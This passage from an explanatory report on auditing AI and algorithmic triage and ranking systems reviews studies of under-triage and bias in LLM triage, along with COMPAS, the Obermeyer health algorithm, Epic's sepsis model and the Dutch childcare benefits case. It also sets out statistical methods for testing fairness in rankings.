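Ramaswamy and colleagues submitted 60 vignettes in 16 versions each, which gave 960 responses. The versions varied four factors, each with two options. The patient was either Black or White and either a man or a woman. Some versions added an anchoring statement, such as someone playing down the symptoms, and some added a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance or transport.

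The emergency figure comes from only 64 of the cases, 16 versions of each of the four vignettes whose only right answer was D. ChatGPT Health chose a less urgent level in 33 of the 64, or 52%. Those four vignettes described just two conditions, each with and without measurements. A worsening asthma attack accounted for 28 of the 33 errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a build-up of acid in the blood, accounted for the other five.

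A referee objected in the journal's published peer reviews that ChatGPT Health had not really faced 960 tests, since most of the variations barely affected its answers. The 64 emergency responses are likewise closer to four tests repeated 16 times. After an earlier comment about the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues added four textbook ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. All 128 of ChatGPT Health's responses were correct.

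Including those responses would lower the error rate to 33 out of 192, or 17%. Neither 17% nor 52% is an estimate of the share of real emergencies that ChatGPT Health misses, because the researchers chose the mix of cases. The contrast between the cases is more informative. ChatGPT Health recognised emergencies with obvious signs but often told a patient with worsening asthma to wait. In some of those answers, it described the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring.

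Of the four factors, only anchoring had a clear effect, and only in cases where two levels were acceptable. In those cases, 13.3% of responses departed from the usual answer with anchoring, compared with 3.3% without it. The researchers found no significant effect of race, but their estimate was very imprecise. The 95% interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.51 to 7.53, so being Black could have had any effect from roughly halving the odds of under-triage to multiplying them by more than seven.

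The test also shows why a pattern in one vignette needs checking in others. ChatGPT Health can display a banner directing users to a crisis line. In one scenario involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in all 16 versions without measurements and in none of the 16 with them, which suggested that the measurements were suppressing it. The researchers then tried more scenarios and found one where the banner appeared in all 16 versions with measurements and in only seven without them. They concluded that the banner was unpredictable.

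### The same cases in other formats

In every prompt, Ramaswamy and colleagues told ChatGPT Health to rely only on the message and to pick a letter even if it would normally ask a question first. They argued that real-world performance was unlikely to be better, because real users give less complete information. That argument holds only if the exam-like format did not itself cause errors.

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested this assumption on six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They used one version of each of the 60 vignettes, in which the patient was a White man and there was no anchoring statement or barrier to care. They first submitted each vignette with the original prompt. They then rewrote it in a patient's own words and submitted it twice, first letting the models answer freely and then requiring a one-letter answer. A doctor compared all the rewrites with the originals,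 and the researchers replaced eight that had changed the urgency or the facts.

The table shows how many responses to the four emergency vignettes under-triaged the patient. Two language models converted the free-text answers into letters, and the ranges show where they disagreed.

| Vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt, 16 versions | Six models, original prompt | Six models, free text | Six models, one letter |
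|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma, with measurements | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with measurements | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The measured error rate tripled when the models answered in free text, but their advice was less alarming than that figure suggests. For ketoacidosis without measurements, they typically told the patient to check their glucose and ketones at once, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient could not take them. The language models that scored the answers had instructions to consider only the main recommendation, so they often recorded this advice as C. When the six models had to choose a letter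 for the same message, they always chose D.

Over all 60 vignettes, accuracy varied much less, from 79% to 84%. An auditor who checked only overall accuracy would have concluded that the format hardly mattered.

Free text also does not always make a system look worse. In an earlier experiment, Fraile Navarro and colleagues wrote their own asthma case and ran it 25 times in each format. Gemini 3.1 Pro never chose the emergency department when it had to pick a letter, but always recommended it in free text. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats. Auditors therefore cannot correct an old result by adding or subtracting a standard amount for its format.

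Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health, in January 2026 and with their prompt, under-triaged these two conditions in about half of its responses. This does not show that it misses half of all emergencies. Fraile Navarro and colleagues found that the format strongly affects the measured rate in six other models. They did not test ChatGPT Health, which was unavailable in their region, so they cannot conclude that it is safer than reported. They also cannot separate changes in the advice from changes in its scoring, because each format produced a new response.

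They do compare their 17% with ChatGPT Health's under-triage rate on the same versions of the four vignettes, which was one in four. That comparison is fragile because, for the asthma case without measurements, the version they used happened to be the only one of 16 that ChatGPT Health sent to the emergency department. For the asthma case with measurements, however, ChatGPT Health under-triaged 13 of the 16 versions with the original prompt. The format alone does not explain that result, because the other models got one of those 13 versions right every time.

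The two teams also disagree about the right answer. The doctor who reviewed the replication did not think the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department. Ramaswamy and colleagues regard the raised carbon dioxide in the version with measurements as a sign of approaching respiratory failure. If C were acceptable for asthma, 28 of the 33 errors would disappear. One reviewer cannot settle the disagreement, but the result depends so heavily on this one label that more raters should assess the case.

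OpenAI responded that the test did not reflect typical use and that the company continuously updates the model, according to Pulse Today's *ChatGPT failed to spot over 50% of medical emergencies, study finds*. Auditors can address the first objection by testing other formats. They can only partly address the second, by recording test dates and keeping the vignettes so that someone can rerun them.

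Jia, Omar and colleagues (2026), in *OpenEvidence Errs on the Safe Side in a Structured Test*, ran the same vignettes on OpenEvidence, a tool for doctors. Weilnhammer and colleagues give OpenEvidence's emergency under-triage rate as 12.5%. Reusing vignettes makes products easier to compare, but this comparison still depends on very few emergencies.

### Counting cases, not responses

Testing the same vignettes many times can make a result look more certain than it is. In the psychiatric test, 15 chatbots gave 415 responses to emergencies and under-triaged in 23 of them, or 5.5%. Treating the responses as independent would give a 95% interval of about 4% to 8%. But every chatbot was tested on the same 28 emergencies, and a difficult case can cause errors in several chatbots. After allowing for this, Weilnhammer and colleagues obtained an interval of 1.8% to 15.9%.

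The psychiatric test also included a free-text format, which made little difference. The chatbots recognised 96% of emergencies in free text and 94% when they had to choose a level. The effect of format evidently varies with the cases and models, so auditors need to measure it each time.

An auditor should report over-triage as well. Of the psychiatric chatbots' 786 errors, 763 were over-triage, and chatbots that missed fewer emergencies tended to over-triage more. A system that treats almost everything as urgent will look safe on emergency vignettes, but in a real queue it would do little to move urgent patients ahead of others.

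An auditor should not use a system's reported confidence to decide which of its answers to trust. In the psychiatric test, the chatbots reported high confidence in their answers for all 23 emergencies they missed.

### Two paired tests of emergency triage

Most of the figures so far depend on experts being right about urgency, but the results of a paired test do not.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, built 9,346 pairs of cases from the records of an emergency department in Boston. The two cases in each pair had the same symptoms, vital signs, age and medical history, but differed in the patient's gender and first name. They invented the names because the records had none, and both names in a pair suggested the same race. Five language models gave each patient a level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

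The researchers calculated a flip rate, the share of pairs where the two patients received different levels. They also calculated a direction ratio, the number of pairs where the woman received the less urgent level divided by the number where the man did. They then repeated the test after removing the name, age and gender.

| Model | Flip rate | Direction ratio | Flip rate without name, age and gender |
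|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

Young and Matthews decided in advance to attribute flip rates below 5% to random variation. They concluded that all five models were sensitive to gender because each exceeded that threshold. To check the threshold, they had submitted 500 cases to Gemini twice and found that the level changed in only 0.4% of them. They did not repeat this check on the other models.

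The last column of the table suggests that some of those models are much less consistent. Without the name, age and gender, the two cases in a pair should be identical, so any remaining flips probably reflect random variation. DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron flipped about as often as before, or more often. A simpler explanation than the one Young and Matthews give, that removing personal details does not reliably reduce flips, is that these three models often change their answers at random. Removing the details might itself make a model less consistent, but either way the three models' high flip rates are weak evidence of gender bias.

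The direction ratio is better evidence, because random variation should favour men and women equally often. DeepSeek gave the woman the less urgent level in about 765 pairs and the man in about 355. For chest pain, the counts were 91 and 10. When the researchers removed the name, age and gender, the ratio fell to 1.00. The researchers could easily have missed this bias if they had compared only group averages. The shares of women and men whom DeepSeek placed in the two most urgent levels differed by only 2.4 percentage points, less than the 5 points the researchers had set as acceptable.

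Changing the name and the gender words separately helped to find the cause. For DeepSeek, the direction ratio was 1.57 when only the gender words changed, and 1.02 when the name changed to another of the same gender and race. The gender words therefore seem to matter more than the name, although changing both had the largest effect.

In *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on 352 records from children's emergency care. They first ran the unchanged records five times. One model gave the same triage level all five times for only 4% of the records, so they excluded it from the bias test. For that test, they added one line at a time to each record, stating something such as the patient's language, insurance or housing, and told the models to ignore this kind of information.

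The results show the importance of choosing the right comparison. When the added line said that a child needed an interpreter, a model called Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer in 26% of cases. But a line saying that the child spoke English changed it in 19%. Much of the effect seems to come from adding any line at all. The two lines did push in different directions, however:

| Added line | More urgent | Less urgent |
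|---|---|---|
| Speaks English | 5% | 14% |
| Needs an interpreter | 17% | 9% |

The model treated children who needed an interpreter as more urgent than those who spoke English. An auditor should therefore compare two versions of a case that both state the attribute. The prompts in the ChatGPT Health test stated race for Black patients but not for White patients, so any difference could have come from the mention of race itself.

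Aljohani and colleagues also added facts that should change the answer. This check, called a positive control, catches a model that appears unbiased only because it ignores every added line. The version of Qwen2.5-7B they had trained for triage changed its answer after 5% of the added lines, compared with 16% for the original. It passed the control, giving a more urgent level every time the added line said that the child was having a seizure. The researchers were testing their own model, so an independent test would be more convincing.

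Some of the added lines could be medically relevant. For example, an ambulance crew's advance warning may be a good reason to treat a child sooner. Auditors should decide before the test which attributes must not affect urgency, because afterwards they may be tempted to find a medical excuse for an awkward result.

### Testing whether a difference is due to chance

Suppose an auditor submits 400 pairs of invented cases that differ only in the claimant's nationality. Both versions get the same result in 384 pairs. The foreign claimant ranks lower in 12 pairs, and the national ranks lower in 4.

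The 384 ties provide no evidence about direction, so the test uses only the other 16. If nationality had no effect, each of these would be equally likely to go either way, like the toss of a coin. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 12 to 4, in either direction, is

p = 2 × [C(16,12) + C(16,13) + C(16,14) + C(16,15) + C(16,16)] / 2¹⁶ = 2 × 2,517 / 65,536 ≈ 0.077

C(16,12) is the number of ways to choose 12 pairs out of 16. The calculation is the exact form of McNemar's test. The result is above the usual threshold of 0.05, so the auditor cannot rule out chance, but has not shown that the system is fair either. The 95% interval for the share of such pairs in which the foreign claimant ranks lower runs from 48% to 93%.

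More pairs would help. If 800 pairs gave a split of 24 to 8, p would be about 0.007. But the auditor has to choose the number of pairs in advance, because someone who keeps adding pairs until p falls below 0.05 will accuse fair systems too often.

The test also assumes that the pairs are independent. Suppose the auditor had written only 40 claims and submitted each with ten pairs of names. If all 16 uneven results came from four claims, three against the foreign claimant and one against the national, the evidence would be much weaker. Treating each claim as one toss of the coin gives a p of 0.625. Writing more claims is usually better than trying more names on the same ones.

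Random variation makes a real bias harder to detect because it adds uneven pairs in both directions. The auditor can reduce it by running each version several times and comparing each version's most common result. An odd number of runs avoids most ties. Repeated runs use up queries, so an auditor with a small query budget has to choose between more cases and more runs.

### Testing a pair in a queue

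To find out whether a difference in scores moves a case across the capacity cutoff, the auditor needs a background list, a fixed set of other cases to rank the pair against.

For the office that investigates the top 100 of 1,000 reports, the auditor prepares 999 background reports, adds one version of the test report and records its rank. The auditor then swaps in the other version and ranks the list again. A pair ranked 96th and 108th has crossed the cutoff, but a pair ranked 300th and 400th has not, because the office would investigate neither version. The auditor counts the crossings in each direction and applies the test above. If 12 pairs cross one way and four the other, p is again 0.077.

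The two versions of a report should not be in the same list, because one would have to rank above the other even if the system treats them identically. They could end up 100th and 101st, for example. If the system breaks ties by arrival time, both versions also need the same arrival time.

If the system scores each case separately, the auditor needs to score the 999 background reports only once. Scoring both versions in each of the 400 pairs adds 800 queries, for a total of 1,799. Scoring the full list again for every version would take 800,000. A report's place is one more than the number of background reports with higher scores.

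If the system ranks the queue as a whole, the auditor has to submit the full list each time and keep the clock, staffing and free beds the same. The auditor should also submit an unchanged list twice to see whether cases move for no reason, and check whether the test case changes the order of the others.

The number of crossings also depends on which cases the auditor chooses. A report that ranks first or last is unlikely to cross the cutoff, even if the system is biased. The auditor can use a trial run to find vignettes that rank near the cutoff, but should report their results separately because they will cross more often than typical cases. The other reports in the list also affect the count. On a busy day, many may have similar scores, so a small change could move a case past dozens of others. The auditor should try several lists, including ones from quiet and busy days, but still count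 a pair tested on multiple lists as one pair.

### What vignettes cannot show

A vignette contains only what its author wrote down. Young and Matthews note that their cases left out the patient's general appearance, breathing effort and ability to walk, as well as reports from relatives and ambulance crews. They describe their study as a test of assigning levels from text and do not call it a test of triage. In a real emergency department, a nurse might notice a patient's grey skin and override the AI's recommendation, or might record the symptoms badly and cause an error that would not appear in a test using well-written vignettes.

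People who use a chatbot also leave things out. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM* discusses a randomised study by Bean and colleagues in which chatbots became much less accurate when real people supplied the information. A good system might recover some of the missing information by asking questions. In the free-text replication of the ChatGPT Health test, 37% of answers included a direct question to the patient, but the test ended before the patient could reply. Fraile Navarro and colleagues recommend scripting the patient's answers in advance, so that every system can ask questions and receive the same facts.

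The right answer to a vignette is also only an expert opinion. The patient is invented, so there is no outcome to check that opinion against.

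## Testing a ranking against past cases

Past cases, unlike vignettes, are real, and the records often show what happened next. An auditor who has each case's group, its score or rank, and its outcome can measure how well the ranking worked without submitting anything to the system. We assume for now that the truth about every case eventually becomes known, although in practice it often does not.

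### Error rates and calibration

In the earlier example of the office with 1,000 reports, 80 of the top 100 come from group A and 20 from group B. The miss rate, which is 1 minus recall, is 20% for group A (7 of 35 urgent reports) and 53% for group B (8 of 15). The false-alarm rate, which is the share of non-urgent reports ranked above the cutoff, is 7.8% for group A (52 of 665) and 4.6% for group B (13 of 285). Group B's higher miss rate and lower false-alarm rate together suggest that the ranking places group B's reports too low.

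To find out, the auditor can check calibration by comparing how often reports with similar scores turn out to be urgent in each group. An auditor who has only ranks can compare bands of the list instead:

| Place in the ranking | Reports from A | Urgent | Reports from B | Urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 80 | 28 (35%) | 20 | 7 (35%) |
| 101–300 | 140 | 5 (3.6%) | 60 | 6 (10%) |
| 301–1,000 | 480 | 2 (0.4%) | 220 | 2 (0.9%) |

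Just below the top-100 cutoff, reports from group B are almost three times as likely to be urgent as reports from group A, so the office would probably catch more urgent reports if it ranked some of group B's higher. An auditor who looked only at the top 100 would miss this, because the ranking looks calibrated there. The band below the cutoff contains only 11 urgent reports, so the difference could still be due to chance, and the auditor should repeat the check on more months of records.

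The most important error rate depends on what happens to people ranked high. If they get an ambulance, the people harmed are those the ranking misses, but if they get a visit from fraud inspectors, false alarms cause more of the harm.

### Why COMPAS got two verdicts

In 2016 the argument over COMPAS, the American tool for predicting reoffending, showed how far these measures can pull apart. ProPublica obtained the scores of more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, and looked up who faced new charges within two years. It counted a medium or high score as a prediction of reoffending. Its published counts give these rates:

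| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False-alarm rate | 45% | 23% |
| Miss rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica relied on the second and third rows, where the false-alarm rate is almost twice as high for Black defendants. Northpointe, the developer, relied on the last row, where the figures for the two groups are close.

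Both sides had their numbers right. Soon afterwards, Jon Kleinberg and colleagues and, separately, Alexandra Chouldechova proved that a tool cannot generally satisfy both standards when the groups reoffend at different rates. The reason is an identity that holds for any group:

false-alarm rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × (1 − miss rate)

Here p is the share of the group that reoffends. If two groups have the same precision and miss rate but different p, their false-alarm rates must differ. If Northpointe's scores had had the same precision and miss rate for white defendants as for Black defendants, the false-alarm rate for white defendants would have been about 27%, still far below the 45% for Black defendants. All three measures can be equal across groups only if the predictor is perfect or the groups reoffend at the same rate.

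Zaccour and colleagues blame such disputes largely on auditors' poor access to data. More access would not have settled this one, because the two sides used the same records and disagreed about which error was unfair. At the office with 1,000 reports, by contrast, the arithmetic can't explain the 33-point gap in miss rates, because the two groups have equal shares of urgent reports.

Because ProPublica had published its data, others could also check its work. In 2019 the economist Matias Barenstein found that ProPublica had kept too many reoffenders in its two-year sample, which raised the overall reoffending rate from about 36% to 45%. The mistake inflated the figures for precision but hardly affected the false-alarm and miss rates, because ProPublica had calculated those separately for people who reoffended and people who did not. Its main finding held, though people still disagreed about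 what it meant.

### When the ranking predicts the wrong thing

The COMPAS records had another weakness, which neither side's statistics could remove. They showed new charges, and not everyone who breaks the law is caught. If the police watch one group more closely, its members will appear to reoffend more often. A score can be perfectly calibrated to a recorded outcome even when that outcome is a biased measure of what matters.

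Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported such a case in health care in *Science* in 2019. American hospitals were using an algorithm to pick patients for a programme that provided nurses and extra appointments for people with complex needs. The researchers had the scores and medical records of about 6,000 Black and 43,500 white patients at one large hospital. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted the patients' future medical costs about equally well for both groups.

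The researchers then compared the scores with illness instead of cost. At the score where the hospital automatically put patients forward for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8. Less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, partly because Black patients had more difficulty getting care. A model that predicted cost therefore ranked them as healthier than they were. The researchers estimated that removing the bias would have raised the proportion of patients above the automatic threshold who were Black from 17.7% to 46.5%.

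The company that made the algorithm repeated the analysis on its own records of about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. When it worked with the researchers on a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, excess illness among Black patients at a given score fell by 84%. New York's insurance and health regulators wrote to UnitedHealth, the company's owner, demanding an explanation.

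The hospital's records showed a problem that the developer's own measure of success had missed. An auditor should ask which outcome the developer trained the model to predict, and test the ranking against at least one other outcome. For a benefit office, the auditor could compare the score with the amount overpaid, proven fraud, and decisions upheld on appeal.

### Accuracy outside the developer's own tests

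Past cases can also show that a ranking is not very good. Epic, a large American electronic patient records company, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warned of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The company reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a test of Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63. At a threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model raised an alert in 18% of stays. Those alerts covered 33% of the sepsis cases, and only 12% of them were for patients who had sepsis.

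Picking 18% of hospital stays at random would have caught about 18% of the sepsis cases, so the model did less than twice as well as chance. It also added little to what doctors already knew. Only 183 patients, or 7% of those with sepsis, had an alert and had not received antibiotics promptly. An auditor of any triage system should check how many of the cases it flags were not already being treated, because a ranking that puts obvious emergencies first may have good recall without helping anyone.

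Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model as a hospital should before using it. In 2022 the company released a revised version and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients first. In 2024 researchers at the same university published another test of the original model. When they counted only scores from before doctors began to act on a suspected infection, the model did little or no better than chance. Some of its apparent skill seems to have come from signs that doctors were already treating the patient, such as test orders.

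In other triage systems too, an auditor should use the score as it stood when staff made the decision and ignore later updates. Otherwise the ranking gets credit for information that staff had collected themselves.

### Why success rates can mislead

Many auditors have less information than these researchers had. They know the groups, the decisions and some outcomes, but not the facts behind the decisions. The economist Gary Becker suggested a test for this situation in 1957, called an outcome test. If a bank's Black borrowers repay their loans more often than its white borrowers, the bank has probably been holding Black applicants to a higher standard. With this test, auditors don't seem to need to know everything the bank knew.

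Comparing average outcomes between groups can be badly misleading, however. Gaebler and Goel (2024), in *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination*, give an example in which a bank lends to everyone who has at least a 50% chance of repaying. In one group, 71% of the borrowers repay, compared with 64% in the other. The bank applied the same standard to both groups, but the first had more applicants well above it. A fair test would compare the people who only just got a loan, and the average over all borrowers is a poor guide to them. This is called the problem of infra-marginality. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016), in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*, used data on 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina to show that it misleads auditors in practice too.

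Gaebler and Goel remedy this by combining the outcome test with a simple comparison of decision rates. They conclude that a bank discriminates against a group only if the group gets loans less often and its borrowers repay more often. In the example above, the group with the higher repayment rate also got more loans, so the combined test does not indicate discrimination.

The combined test is reliable if the share of applicants who belong to a given group steadily rises or falls as the estimated chance of repayment rises. This is roughly true when the bank finds both groups equally easy to judge, but it can fail when one group is easier to judge. In another of their examples, a bank lends to everyone whose estimated chance of repayment is at least 50%. It lends to 50% of one group and 38% of the other, and their repayment rates are 62% and 67% respectively. Both halves of the test then wrongly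 indicate discrimination. A triage auditor should be wary of this error when one group's records are much thinner, for example because many of its members don't speak the staff's language.

*Bias at the Borderline* (2026), an audit of decisions on scientific papers, points out that agreement between the two tests is evidence of a higher bar, but disagreement is not evidence of equal treatment. For example, the office with 1,000 reports investigates 11% of A's reports and only 7% of B's, but 35% of the investigated reports in each group are urgent, so the combined test is inconclusive. The test averages over the whole top 100, so it cannot detect the difference just below the cutoff.

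### An outcome test for ranked lists

A ranked list gives the auditor something better than an average, because it shows which cases the system considered almost equal. Roth, Saint-Jacques and Yu (2021), in *An Outcome Test of Discrimination for Ranked Lists*, built a test on this. The auditor needs many lists, with the group and outcome of the case in each position, but does not need the scores or the facts behind them. The test has four steps:

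1. Take two neighbouring positions, such as 50th and 51st, and find all the lists where a case from group A is directly above one from group B.
2. Subtract the average outcome of the lower cases from that of the higher ones. If the outcome is urgency, count 1 for an urgent case and 0 for any other.
3. Test whether the difference is below zero by more than chance would explain.
4. Repeat for other positions and for B above A, A above A and B above B, using a joint test that allows for the number of comparisons.

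If the system ranks cases by how likely they are to be urgent, whatever their group, the higher case should be urgent at least as often as the lower one:

E[Y_higher − Y_lower | groups of the two cases] ≥ 0

Y is the outcome and E is the average over the lists. If the difference is negative, the office could have found urgent cases sooner by swapping the two cases whenever it saw that combination of groups. It is enough to compare neighbouring positions, because if 50th place is at least as urgent as 51st, and 51st as 52nd, then 50th is at least as urgent as 52nd.

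Suppose a report from A was in 50th place and one from B in 51st on 400 lists, and the office investigated both each time. The report from A was urgent on 24 lists (6%) and the report from B on 44 (11%). The difference is −0.05, with a standard error of about 0.02. If the two rates were really equal, a gap that far below zero would arise by chance about once in 200 times. The auditor could then say that the ranking had placed reports from B too low at that point.

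Roth and colleagues tried the test on an algorithm that LinkedIn used to notify people about jobs. They ranked the top 11 candidates for each of about 193,000 jobs by the algorithm's score, and counted an outcome as good if the candidate applied or attracted a recruiter's attention. When a man was ranked directly below a woman, he had the better average outcome at all ten pairs of positions, significantly so at eight. Men also had the better outcome when ranked directly above a woman, so the algorithm was underrating men.

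One of the authors worked at LinkedIn, so they could check this against the scores, which an outside auditor usually wouldn't have. Men did have better outcomes than women with the same score, which supports the method. But few triage systems produce close to 193,000 lists. A police force that makes one list a day would need more than a year to collect the 400 in the example, even if every list had the right combination of groups.

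The test assumes that the ranking should predict the outcome the auditor chose. If an auditor had chosen medical cost as the outcome, the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied might well have passed.

The test also assumes that a case's position does not change its outcome, but triage is meant to change outcomes. A patient seen early may never become critically ill, and will then look less urgent in the records than one who waited. Roth and colleagues correct for such effects by multiplying the lower-ranked case's outcome by a factor, but the auditor has to know how large the effect is. They suggest an experiment that puts cases in random order, which a hospital could hardly allow. Comparing pairs from the same group offers a partial check. If the lower-ranked patient also does worse when both belong to group A, early treatment or generally poor ranking is a more likely explanation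 than bias.

Finally, the test can miss bias. If a list is short, neighbouring cases may differ so much in urgency that a small penalty for one group never reverses their average order. Roth and colleagues also proved that whenever a set of lists passes, the ranking would be unbiased under some set of hidden facts. An auditor with only groups and outcomes can't rule those facts out, so a pass means the records contain no evidence of this kind of bias.

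### Removing legitimate factors

Some auditors can see the facts about each case and its rank but have no reliable data on outcomes. They can still test whether a person's group affects their rank after controlling for the facts that ought to affect it. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026) gives the example of a ranking that correlates with gender only because gender correlates with education, which may be a legitimate requirement for the job. A simple comparison of men's and women's ranks would flag that ranking as biased. It could also miss bias in a ranking that puts women below equally qualified men, if the women were better qualified on average.

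Ferrara, Abrate and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing for Demographic Bias in Opaque Rankings*, offer a method called CONDOR, which works on a single list and needs no queries. It proceeds as follows:

1. For every pair of people, calculate how similar they are in the legitimate facts, in the protected attribute (such as race), and in rank.
2. Remove the part of the similarity in rank, and of the similarity in the attribute, that the legitimate facts can predict. This works like a regression but also captures relationships that aren't straight lines.
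3. Measure how strongly the two remainders go together, on a scale from 0 to 1.
4. Give everyone a random value of the attribute, drawn to fit their legitimate facts, and calculate the score again. Do this 1,000 times. The share of these scores that equal or exceed the real one is the p-value.

CONDOR also first tests whether rank and the attribute are related before removing the effect of the legitimate facts. If neither test finds a link, CONDOR concludes that the attribute has no influence. A link that remains in the second test is direct, while one that disappears is indirect and runs through the legitimate facts, as when gender affects rank through education.

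They regard the fourth combination, a link that appears only after removing the effect of the legitimate facts, as causally impossible, but it can occur when two influences cancel out. If reports from group B describe more serious events and the system also penalises group B, group B's reports may end up spread evenly through the list. An auditor who gets this result should investigate it.

In tests on artificial rankings of 1,000 people, CONDOR generally detected a direct influence where there was one. When the researchers replaced the protected attribute in real data with random noise, CONDOR correctly found no influence, while two older methods reported one. The researchers also applied it to five public datasets, including the COMPAS dataset, and found no influence for most attributes. They ranked people by the outcome recorded in each dataset, such as reoffending, and did not use COMPAS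 scores, so the results don't show whether COMPAS was fair.

CONDOR's score has no sign, so the auditor has to work out which group is worse off. The method also assumes that the system used no relevant information beyond what the auditor has. If a nurse's notes influenced the ranking and the auditor never received them, a good medical reason could look like direct discrimination.

The hardest part is deciding which facts are legitimate. A model that does not take race as an input ranks people only by its other inputs. If the auditor accepts all of those as legitimate, race can't explain any more of the ranking, and the model will pass however it treats people. The cost-based health algorithm did not use race, so it would have passed this way. If a benefit office's score used postcodes, the verdict could depend entirely on whether the auditor had accepted them as a legitimate sign of risk.

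No statistical test can decide which facts a ranking may legitimately use. An auditor can at least publish the list of legitimate facts before running the test, explain each one, and show how the result changes without the doubtful ones. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) recommends fixing the whole protocol in advance. Its analysis of car insurance in Illinois controlled for risk and geography, and still found that people in minority postcodes paid $34 to $158 more a year than people in comparable white ones. Geography is closely tied to race in American cities, so a gap that remains after controlling for it is hard to dismiss.

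The paper also adopts the stricter of the two presumptions that Cen and Alur describe, so a company passes only if there is positive evidence that any gap is small, such as a confidence interval wholly within the tolerance.

### When a difference in rates is enough

Equality law can handle legitimate factors another way, by making the audited body prove them. This happened after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority treated thousands of parents as fraudsters over small mistakes or none. Dozens of parents complained to the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights that the authority had targeted them because of their origin. They could not prove this individually because their files did not show why the authority had selected them.

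The institute therefore examined everyone who received the benefit in 2014 (527,838 people) and 2018 (664,036 people). College voor de Rechten van de Mens' *Vooronderzoek naar de vermeende discriminerende effecten van de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen* (2022) describes the analysis. The institute had a record for each person, which it analysed at the authority's offices on the authority's laptops, although the case is sometimes cited as an audit from group totals alone. The comparison was simple enough to make from a table of totals.

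The institute counted people as being of foreign origin if they had a foreign nationality, alone or alongside a Dutch one, or had immigrated since 1989. It then compared how often the authority had selected each group for checks. One route was a risk classification model, an algorithm that scored applications and sent high scorers to an official. These are the shares selected:

| | Foreign origin | Dutch origin |
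|---|---|---|
| Risk classification model, 2014 | 2.69% | 0.33% |
| Risk classification model, 2018 | 0.91% | 0.16% |
| All forms of checking, 2014 | 21.38% | 11.03% |
| All forms of checking, 2018 | 23.02% | 18.33% |

The institute's summary, *Hadden de werkwijzen van de Belastingdienst/Toeslagen discriminerende effecten?*, states that the model selected people of foreign origin 8.39 times as often in 2014. That figure is an odds ratio, which compares the two groups' odds of selection, meaning the number of people selected divided by the number not selected. An odds ratio is close to the ratio of the percentages for rare events, but it exaggerates the difference between the groups for common ones. For all forms of checking in 2014, the odds ratio was 2.19, but people of foreign origin were 1.94 times as likely to be checked. An auditor who publishes an odds ratio should also give the percentages.

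This was a weaker statistical test of bias than the others because the institute did not ask whether the checks had found mistakes or adjust for any legitimate factors. A fair system might also have selected people of foreign origin more often if they had made more errors in their applications.

That did not matter at the first stage of a discrimination case. European case law requires a comparison of everyone subject to a practice, to establish whether it affects a considerably larger percentage of one group. A smaller difference can also count if it persists over a long period. The other side has to explain the difference later. The institute found enough evidence to presume indirect discrimination, in which an apparently neutral practice particularly affects one group. The tax authority then had to prove in each case that its methods were suitable and necessary for a legitimate aim.

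*Vragen van het lid Heite* (Heite and Achahbar, 2024), a set of parliamentary questions and the Dutch government's answers, records six rulings by the institute up to autumn 2024. The institute found unlawful indirect discrimination in all six cases, because the authority could not show that less drastic methods would have failed. It did not find direct discrimination in any of them, which would have required evidence that officials had treated a parent differently because of their origin. In the most recent case, the authority no longer contested the claim of indirect discrimination.

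The institute's rulings are not binding, and Verburgt (2022), in *Dit College moet ophouden voor rechter te spelen*, criticized them for changing little while exposing the accused to public blame. But the institute has since applied the same presumption to complaints about other years and to parents with foreign surnames. Because of one table of selection rates, many people have not had to prove what happened in their own file.

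## Missing outcomes and human overrides

In practice, many outcomes are missing from the records of past cases, and the ranking itself changes some of the others.

### Misses that nobody sees

In the office with 1,000 reports, the 15 urgent ones that the ranking missed are among the 900 that nobody opens. An auditor who has only the office's records can therefore calculate the ranking's precision but not its recall.

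Missing outcomes can also make an error permanent. If the office trains its next model only on reports it investigated, the new model will have little data on the kinds of report the old one ranked too low. It may rank them too low again, and the error will still not appear in the records.

Which outcomes are missing depends on the decision. A court learns whether defendants reoffend on bail only if it releases them. A hospital learns about some of the cases it missed when patients come back sicker, but a patient may go to a different hospital.

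### When help prevents the predicted harm

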